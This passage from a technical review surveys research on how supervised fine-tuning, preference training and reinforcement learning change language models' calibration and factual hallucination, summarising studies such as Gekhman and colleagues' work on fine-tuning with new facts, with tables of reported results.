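Every stage made high confidence less reliable. SFT caused the largest proportional increase in high-confidence errors, about fourfold, while DPO added the most, 363 compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. If the tuned checkpoints ran in their chat format, the chat template also accounts for some of the SFT increase, but it would not explain the later increases.

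The counts of near-certain errors are again only rough, since the base model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, makes 63 here but 38 in the comparison of five model pairs.

In one series of Mistral models, the base model made 186 confident errors at a 95% threshold, compared with 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is weak evidence of better calibration, because that model answered in sentences of about ten tokens or more, and having several possible wordings lowers the average token probability even when the model assigns the fact itself a high probability. At an 80% threshold, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

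The preprint also measures the entropy of the first token, which is how widely the model spreads its probability at the start of the answer. In the Mistral lineage, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. This measure avoids the length problem, but if an assistant regularly begins its answers with "The", the first token can be almost certain while the fact remains in doubt. The measure is more convincing for Tulu 3, whose short answers reach the fact sooner. Its entropy fell from 3.63 to 2.82 after SFT, 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 after RLVR.

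Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this difficulty by grouping sampled answers by meaning, and their comparison of a similar Mistral lineage also singled out DPO.

### When supervised fine-tuning harms calibration and when it helps

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied SFT without preference training. They fine-tuned three base models on general instruction data and tested them on exam questions in many languages. They measured confidence as a normalised score over the possible answers, so the model didn't have to generate any text.

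On GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, ECE rose in every case:

- For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it went from 0.023 to 0.071 or 0.073, depending on the instruction dataset, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.
- For Mistral-7B, it went from 0.041 to 0.053 or 0.066.
- For Gemma2-2B, it went from 0.051 to 0.185 or 0.317.

On the questions in Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose and accuracy did not.

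Results were more mixed on the second test, MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and gives up to ten answer choices per question. Accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, which doesn't match the abstract's description of marginal or non-existent gains. ECE increased for Gemma and LLaMA but fell for Mistral, from 0.150 to about 0.13.

Huang, Lu and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the example's next token slightly below the usual 100% and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. On GlobalMMLU, this reduced LLaMA's ECE to 0.032 or 0.038 and Gemma's to about 0.044, with almost no change in accuracy. This suggests that targets of 100% contribute to the problem but doesn't prove it, because label smoothing would lower confidence whatever the cause of the overconfidence.

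*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found that SFT had the opposite effect. The Amazon researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. They trained each copy for 1,600 steps on the same set of questions, drawn from the seven benchmark tasks they later used for testing.

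For classification tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model "Is this answer correct?" and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Both measures use token probabilities, but the second uses those of the model's verdict on the answer rather than those of the answer itself.

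| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. On ECE, that is true only relative to SFT, since both improved on the starting model. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, while DPO lowered it slightly. The starting model's developer had already trained it with GRPO, and Xie and colleagues tested no base model. Their experiment therefore compares ways of continuing to train an assistant, and can't show how much the first round of reinforcement learning had worsened calibration.

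They attribute GRPO's lower ECE to accuracy rising toward an unchanged level of confidence. This explanation fits the averages, but GRPO must also have changed the confidence scores themselves. On TriviaQA without documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 even though accuracy barely moved, from 54.2% to 54.4%.

Those scores remained extreme in both directions. When the researchers sorted the GRPO model's trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence, the fifth group had an average confidence of 1% and was right 44% of the time. The sixth had an average confidence of 96% and was right 67% of the time. Overconfidence therefore describes only part of the miscalibration, since the model was also much too doubtful about some answers.

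SFT succeeded because, for mathematics and trivia, the training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" after a mixture of right and wrong answers. The next-token loss then directly trained the probability of "Yes" to match how often such answers are right. GRPO and DPO used the same questions but didn't optimise a proper loss on the replies. The comparison is strong evidence that the objective matters when a model learns to judge its answers. But ordinary assistant training lacks these self-assessment questions, so the result doesn't imply that another round of standard SFT would repair an overconfident assistant.

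### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model's confidence can change as it works through a problem. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics. They are the original and three versions trained with SFT, GRPO or on-policy distillation. The SFT version learned from correct solutions written by a larger model, and the GRPO version was rewarded for right answers. In on-policy distillation, the smaller model writes its own solutions and a larger one supplies target probabilities for each token.

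Their confidence score rises as a model concentrates probability on a single next token. The score doesn't estimate the chance of being right, so ECE can't be computed for it, and the researchers tested only how well it ranks problems or solutions. To rank problems, they took the score for the first token of the reply, before any reasoning, and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. To rank solutions, they averaged the score over each one, kept the 10% with the highest averages and held the vote among those.

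| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than guessing, which means the GRPO model tended to be more confident at the outset on problems it went on to fail. Reversing its ranking would give 0.680, the highest average in the table, so its confidence still contained information but would mislead anyone who took it at face value. The averages give equal weight to four tests, two of which are AIME exams with only 30 problems each, but the reversal also appears on MATH500, which has 500 problems. AUROC there fell from 0.613 in the original model to 0.255 after GRPO.

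Once the solutions were complete, the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful of the four. Filtering by confidence raised its voting accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered the SFT model's by more than five. Most of the GRPO model's gain came from the AIME exams, especially the 2025 exam, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, a difference of only three or four problems.

Li and colleagues tracked the scores through solutions to AIME 2024 problems to see where this difference arose. With GRPO, right and wrong solutions started with nearly the same confidence and separated after the model had committed to an approach. With on-policy distillation, wrong solutions became more confident than right ones towards the end. With SFT, the gap stayed fairly steady, so the SFT model was the best one for stopping weak solutions early. Stopping its least confident solutions to cut token use to 30% of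 the original raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

### Which stage does the most harm

Preference training by DPO has most consistently made models' confidence in their final answers less reliable. It added the most near-certain errors to Tulu 3, broke semantic calibration in the Mistral lineage, and produced the lowest AUROC when Xie and colleagues compared three objectives. In that comparison, however, it reduced the ECE of a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so whether a method appears to help or harm can depend on the model it is applied to.

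The evidence on SFT is more mixed. SFT quadrupled Tulu 3's near-certain errors and usually raised ECE in the multilingual study, yet it gave Xie and colleagues their best results. The training data may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues tested their model on the tasks it had trained on, including judging its own answers, whereas general instruction data contain little that would teach a model how often it answers Yoruba exam questions correctly. SFT for an ordinary assistant is more like that in the multilingual study, so it is safer to expect some loss of calibration.

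The effect of reinforcement learning with automatic checks depends on when confidence is measured. It increased near-certain factual errors in Tulu 3 and reversed the confidence ranking of problems before reasoning, but made the ranking of finished mathematical solutions more useful. These findings are compatible because a model can rank its solutions well even when its probabilities are far too high. They also come from different subjects, and the improvement in ranking may not carry over to factual questions, where reasoning often can't supply a fact the model lacks.

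## Supervised fine-tuning as imitation of answers the model may not know

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to write what a demonstrator would write, but the demonstrator and the model know different things. Leo Gao argued in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that this difference is enough to make a model overconfident. Behaviour cloning trains a system to give expert demonstrations the highest possible probability, and SFT applies it to text.

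Suppose that the demonstrator's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on a fact $h$ that the model lacks. The best the model can do is to average over the possible facts:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_h p(y\mid x,h)\,p(h\mid x).$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to randomly picking a value of $h$ according to the model's beliefs and then writing what the demonstrator would have written if that value were true, so the model states a guess as though it had looked it up.

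Gao's main example is a model learning when to ask for information. Someone with good common sense rarely needs to ask about everyday matters, so a model that copies that person's habits but has less common sense will ask too rarely. It will guess instead, and its output won't show which parts are guesses. If the model knows more than the person it copies, it will ask for information it doesn't need.

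John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to factual questions in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. In an example reported by The Decoder, a labeller writes the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the correct answer, "Solo". If the model has stored this fact, training teaches it to answer from stored information. If it hasn't, training can lower the loss by making the model memorise the pair, which helps only with this question, or by making it give more probability to film titles whenever a question asks for one. The second change carries over to new questions, so the model learns to produce a title whether or not it has information to support the answer.

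The opposite error occurs when the labeller knows less than the model. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) gives the example of a labeller who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden and writes "I don't know". Training on that reply teaches a model that knows the answer to withhold it. Labellers can't reliably avoid either error, because they can't see what the model knows.

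The argument applies most directly to how answers are worded. A model that perfectly imitated confident answers about birthdays would state a single date without hedging, even if it gave every date the same probability. Its token probabilities could be well calibrated while its wording was badly overconfident. The argument is therefore compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that an SFT model can remain semantically calibrated.

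### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a precise version of this idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the fine-tuning questions it can't answer. This guess is the distribution of responses that minimizes total loss on those questions, and the model should fall back on it when asked other unfamiliar questions.

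"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" describes experiments in which Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on MMLU and TriviaQA. Questions were rated as less familiar the worse the base model did on them. In one MMLU training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the familiar questions kept this even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

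The TriviaQA experiment compared models fine-tuned on three sets of labels. The first model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as familiarity fell. The third had just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were unrelated to familiarity, and so were its abstentions. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the models differed only in their labels. Kang and colleagues' second model learned when to express uncertainty because its labels depended on what the base model knew. This qualifies a suggestion in Schulman's lecture that demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when.

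Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining earned 0, it abstained. Guessing at random among four answer choices earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Gao had expected reinforcement learning to encourage calibration because a miscalibrated agent earns less reward, but these results show that the effect depends on the reward for abstaining.

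The mismatch can also affect a reward model, which may have to score claims about facts it hasn't learned. Kang and colleagues built two reward models from Llama 2 7B. They trained one on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5 and the other on texts written by Llama 2 7B itself, with both sets scored for accuracy by an automatic fact-checker. On unfamiliar subjects, the first reward model greatly overestimated how accurate a text was. The second did not, because Llama's own texts on such subjects were usually wrong and it had learned to give them low scores. An SFT model's statements were true 47% of the time in biographies and 45% in plot summaries. Further training with the first reward model raised these figures to 53% and 54%, and with the second to 64% and 80%.

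These experiments used models fine-tuned for a single task, and the theory describes entirely unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues do not settle what happens when a model knows part of an answer, which is common in practice.

### Learning from better-informed sources

If the imitation argument is right, more accurate training answers can make a model less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found an example when they trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 for testing. The base model wrote some of the training biographies alone and others with access to retrieved documents. The table gives FActScore, the percentage of a text's factual claims that a checker finds correct.

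| Model | FActScore | Correct and wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 and 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 and 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 and 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 and 23.7 |
| DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 and 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-backed biographies to the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 and 34.9 |

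The retrieval-backed biographies were much more accurate, yet SFT on them produced a slightly less accurate model than SFT on the base model's own texts. The difference was 2.2 points, or about two extra false claims per biography. DPO had a much larger effect, perhaps because it directly rewards whatever distinguishes the retrieval-backed texts, including details that the model can't produce without retrieval. Lin and colleagues infer that information new to the model reduced its accuracy, but they did not measure which facts it had already learned.

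Their larger experiment used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The base model, shown five example biographies, had a FActScore of 53.1, which fell to 44.7 after SFT on the human answers. When the base model's own answers replaced the human ones for factual questions, the score was 49.5, and the model followed instructions about as well. Length explains part of the fall. SFT on the human answers taught the model to say more, and most of what it added was false. Correct facts per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, while wrong ones rose from 13.5 to 26.8. The benefit of using the model's own answers also varied between tests. On a mixed set of 141 factual instructions, the two kinds of training data gave nearly the same FActScore (54.2 and 54.4), although the model trained on its own answers made fewer false claims.

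Wee and Baghdadi tested a prediction from Schulman's lecture that small models trained on the output of larger ones would learn to hallucinate more. They asked LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B the same TriviaQA questions and made a training set from each model's replies, keeping the correct ones and replacing the incorrect ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions after each of five passes over the data.

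With labels from the larger model, the 7B model gave an average of 125% more wrong answers than with its own labels (range 44% to 234%). It also gave 11% more correct answers and abstained 16% less often. Over the five tests combined, the share of its attempted answers that were wrong rose from 9% to 16%.

A less damaging explanation also fits the published counts: the larger model's labels could have made the 7B model more willing to answer in general. Because the 13B model knew more, it produced fewer "I don't know" labels. On average, training on its labels led to about 1,570 more attempted answers per test, with equal increases in right and wrong ones. A control with the same number of "I don't know" labels, as in Kang and colleagues' third TriviaQA model, would separate this effect from the mismatch in knowledge.

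All three studies found an effect in the same direction, but each used a different design. They all used Llama models from 2023, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

### Overconfidence from facts the model already knows

Training a model on answers it already knows can also make it overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions from OpenBookQA. They counted a question as known if the model's most likely answer was right under all ten versions of the prompt, and as unknown if the model never answered it correctly, even when sampled repeatedly. They made six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones.

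ECE rose as the share of known questions increased, and even a training set with one known question in five gave worse calibration than a set with none. The same pattern appeared in three other models and on medical questions that required a written answer. When the model trained only on known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it exceeded 85% on both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions and 0.77 for the one trained on known questions.

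A model that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident in those answers, and the extra confidence carries over to test questions that it gets wrong. Overfitting makes many image classifiers overconfident in a similar way. On unknown questions, the model initially favours a wrong answer, so becoming more confident in that answer would increase the loss until the model's answer changes.

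This finding is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 result that training on new facts makes models less accurate, because calibration depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy and 95% average confidence is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If its accuracy fell to 75% and its confidence to 78%, it would be less accurate but overconfident by only 3 points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, accuracy changed irregularly with the mix of questions, so they do not show a steady tradeoff between accuracy and calibration.

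If a model never picks the right option for an "unknown" question in a multiple-choice test, it probably has a consistent preference for a wrong one, since a model with no idea of the answer would sometimes be right by chance. Training on such questions corrects confident mistakes, which is different from teaching the model facts it lacked. The medical questions are closer to that case.

Simply removing known questions is an unreliable remedy. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset but worsened on OpenBookQA. They instead developed a method called CogCalib, which treats known and unknown examples differently during training:

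$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+I\,\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cal}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is a penalty on excessive confidence, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The switch $I$ is 1 if the loss on the example is below a threshold, which suggests that the model already knows the answer, and 0 otherwise. The method uses a separate set of questions to update the threshold as the model learns. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with label smoothing as the penalty.

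| Dataset | Accuracy, standard SFT → CogCalib | ECE, standard SFT | ECE, SFT with temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% → 85.6% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% → 81.6% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% → 80.1% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% → 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% → 90.2% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

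The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, ECE on psychology questions was 0.234 with standard SFT and 0.148 with this version of CogCalib. Applying the penalty to every example lowered accuracy, apparently because it interfered with learning the unknown answers.

Ordinary instruction data contain both answers the model already knows and answers it doesn't, and both can make it overconfident. Training on unknown answers can teach the model to word its guesses as knowledge, while training on known answers raises its token probabilities. The same new fact could therefore improve calibration as Wang and colleagues measure it and still encourage the model to answer when it should abstain.

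### What the imitation argument predicts

If imitation causes the extra hallucinations, they should depend on whether the model already knows the training answers, not just on whether those answers are true. Replacing unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" should reduce the errors, as it did for Kang and colleagues. The errors should also appear early, once the model has learned the expected form of answer, even if it hasn't memorised the new facts.

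The argument also predicts that the damage will mostly affect questions the model couldn't answer before. SFT should turn hedges and refusals into guesses but leave known answers intact. If a model starts to miss questions it used to answer correctly, and misses more of them as it memorises new facts, interference between facts is a better explanation.

Guesses that come from imitation should vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly, because nothing makes one plausible answer much more probable than the others. But most of the near-certain errors that Huang, Li and colleagues counted in tuned models did not vary in this way. Imitation may explain why those models answered at all, though something else must have concentrated their probability on one false answer.

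## What happens when fine-tuning data contains new facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it get questions wrong that it could answer before, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than teach it to imitate confident answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The new facts did little harm early in training, but by the time the model had memorised them, it was missing many questions it used to answer correctly.

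### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The facts came from EntityQuestions, a set of short questions generated from Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen examples of the same kind of question and their answers. For every prompt, they collected one greedy answer, for which the model takes the most likely token at each step, and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. Their method, SliCK, uses the 170 answers to each question to put the fact in one of four classes.

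| Class | Rule | Example and correct answer | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
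| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

For Toledo District, the greedy answer was Punta Gorda with some prompts and Belmopan with others. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers.

The method counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so it can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that didn't match and found that 90 were wrong, while the rest were paraphrases or differed only in how specific they were. The Unknown class still seems sound, because models fine-tuned on each class of facts got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

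### The damage comes late in training

Each training set contained 6,142 questions of 12 kinds, such as where someone was born or which label a musician records for. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown facts and trained all the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes over the data. No person, place or other entity from the training set appeared in the test set, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training. They therefore treat lower test accuracy as a sign of more hallucination about facts the model already knew. They count WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model rarely produced, as known, so the results for HighlyKnown facts are the clearest evidence of damage.

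The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest.

A training set with more Unknown examples has fewer Known ones, so the lower accuracy might have come from a shortage of useful data. To test this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. This made almost no difference at peak accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained without Unknown examples had lost little accuracy and were clearly better than those trained on the full sets. The gap was larger where more Unknown examples had been deleted.

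A linear regression summarises the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{known}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and accuracy is a percentage. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the data is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by $0.5\times 8.3$, or about 4.2 points. The measured drop with that mixture was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

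The equation predicts the size of the fall better than the level of accuracy. For half-Unknown data after 50 epochs, it predicts 36.4%, but actual accuracy was about 39%. It also understates the harm when there are no Known examples. For a model that has memorised only Unknown facts, it predicts 28.6%, but actual accuracy was 25.8%. Going from half Unknown to all Unknown therefore lowered accuracy by 13 points, compared with the 7.8 that a straight line would give.

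Fine-tuning on new facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven such kinds, such as who founded a company or wrote a book, after excluding any too similar to the training questions. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds used in training. They conclude that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its own knowledge, much as one would expect from the imitation argument.

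### Which facts are best to train on

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one class of facts at a time and on a natural mixture of all four. The table shows accuracy at the peak and after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
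| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

The fourth row is the hardest to explain by imitation. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had fallen by 40 points, although the base model's greedy answer to each of them had been right with all ten prompts. The test set has 2,464 such questions, so the model lost a net total of about 980 right answers, four fifths of the whole decline. A habit of guessing would explain false answers to questions the base model couldn't answer, but it could answer these. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reinterprets the effect as factual forgetting. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has lost a fact or still stores it but no longer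 produces it, and Gekhman and colleagues deliberately count both cases as hallucination.

Surprisingly, MaybeKnown facts made better training data than HighlyKnown ones. At peak accuracy, about four fifths of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was about ten points higher. The model apparently learned to give the right answer more reliably when its knowledge was shaky, which it couldn't learn from questions it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style, contrary to a strong reading of the "superficial alignment hypothesis". At peak accuracy, the natural mixture did about as well as MaybeKnown facts alone, so a developer who stops training in time may not need to select the data so carefully.

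### Stopping early, filtering and relabelling

The results suggest stopping training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks, or removing Unknown facts beforehand. But an assistant learns many tasks at once, and the best stopping point may differ between them. Filtering takes a lot of computation, since sorting the whole dataset required more than 15 million model answers. It is also harder with long answers, which may contain both known and new facts. Removing only Unknown facts would leave WeaklyKnown ones, which also did considerable harm in long training. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 nevertheless tried to keep their instruction data consistent with what the model had learned in pre-training.

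The third remedy keeps the Unknown questions but changes their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the training set in which half the questions were Unknown. The model trained on the relabelled data was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, but at the peak it answered only 58.7% of the test questions. The table converts the published figures to shares of all test questions.

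| Training answers | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Relabelled, at the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original, after 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Relabelled, after 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, relabelling eliminated about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 7 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. With long training, the share of right answers fell by about 2 points with relabelling, compared with 4 without it.

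### Other models and shorter training

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short answers, and did not mix in other tasks as instruction tuning normally does. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, ran a similar experiment on five Llama models, also with EntityQuestions. They sorted facts by how often the base model completed them correctly and gave each level of mastery equal weight in the final score. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% after training on 1,920 facts it had never got right, 57.5% after training on facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time, and 53.9% after training on the facts it knew best. Partly known facts were again the best to train on. The larger Llama 3 70B did no better, with corresponding scores of 40.8%, 54.9% and 51.8%.

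These models had seen each fact only once, but this need not conflict with the finding that damage comes late, because the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a model has trained. Ye and colleagues updated the weights after every eight examples, so one pass made 240 updates, about as many as five passes in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. The model trained on never-known facts scored 8.9 points higher with only 240 training facts, or 30 updates. A developer therefore can't assume that one or two epochs are safe, and needs to test the model on facts it knew beforehand.

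Developers often train a LoRA adapter instead of updating all of a model's weights. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina et al., 2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts, then retested the model on all 21,036 questions in the dataset. The original model had declined to answer 15% of them. After it learned one new fact, refusals fell by about three quarters, and after ten they disappeared. With ten new facts, 409 of the 2,732 HighlyKnown facts also became Unknown. The same training run can therefore make a model guess, as the imitation explanation predicts, and lose facts it knew well.

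Some of those models also began to overuse certain answers. Among the about 210,000 answers given after training on ten new facts, the most common was "Alençon", the name of a French town, which appeared 9,393 times. The learning rate was 100 times that used by Gekhman and colleagues, which may have made the results more extreme, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate.

Mixing in known facts did not consistently help. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten HighlyKnown facts for each new one, the share of facts that dropped to a lower class rose with 1, 50, 100 and 500 new facts but fell with 10 and 3,000. With 3,000 new facts, the share fell from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%, so part of the benefit may have come from learning less.

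### New facts of one kind

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people to control what a model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further pre-training. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other half for testing. In each comparison, they replaced the known people with new ones only in the questions about one attribute, and trained for three epochs.

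| Attribute with new facts | Accuracy on that attribute | Average accuracy on the other three | Accuracy on real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% → 25.2% | 53.7% → 52.0% | 19.9% → 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% → 32.2% | 50.3% → 48.6% | 19.9% → 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% → 24.4% | 54.7% → 53.7% | 19.9% → 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% → 17.9% | 57.3% → 55.7% | 19.9% → 14.3% |

The model lost more than half its accuracy on the affected attribute but very little on the other three, for which training still used known people. It lost more on real-world questions, which had no such examples in training. Tests on real facts from EntityQuestions showed the same pattern, with accuracy on the affected kind of question falling by a relative 37%. On invented people, the fall was even larger in Qwen2.5-32B, at 74%, though that model was trained with different settings.

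The share of new facts within an attribute mattered more than their share of the whole training set. When Dang and colleagues gradually replaced known examples with new ones, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once new facts dominated. When they also removed the remaining known examples of that attribute, even a few new facts severely reduced accuracy. This is consistent with the steep loss in Gekhman and colleagues' all-Unknown training set. However, removing the known examples also removes any training in answering that kind of question from memory. Comparison with a model trained on no examples of the attribute would show how much of the loss comes from the new facts.

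Reasoning tasks gave similar results. When the model learned to decide whether two new people had attended the same university, its accuracy on the same question about people it already knew fell from 77.7% to 56.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Dang and colleagues also report that this kind of training harmed plain factual questions more than other reasoning tasks. That comparison is less certain, because accuracy on questions about majors, which showed the largest losses, rose in six of the twelve experiments and fell in the other six.

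The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues rewrote each reasoning task in several ways and measured the relative loss of accuracy after training on new facts with the original wording. The loss was 25.6% on the original task, 16.6% on questions that used nearly the same words but asked something different, such as whether a birth year was even instead of odd, and 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning in different words. This makes it less likely that the model had become more willing to guess about everything.

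The researchers looked for a cause of the errors in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. After training on new facts, the person's name had less influence when the model began to state the fact, and accuracy tended to fall as that influence weakened. A penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced errors on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the named entity fell further even as accuracy improved, so weaker attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

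One remedy, KnownPatch, puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. When a model trained first on new facts and then on known facts, with the known facts making up 20% of the data, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. The added facts were not about the people in the test, so the model must still have stored much of the information it had stopped producing. Known facts may not always help this much. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that replaying old knowledge during fine-tuning only partly prevented its loss.

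### Training in two stages

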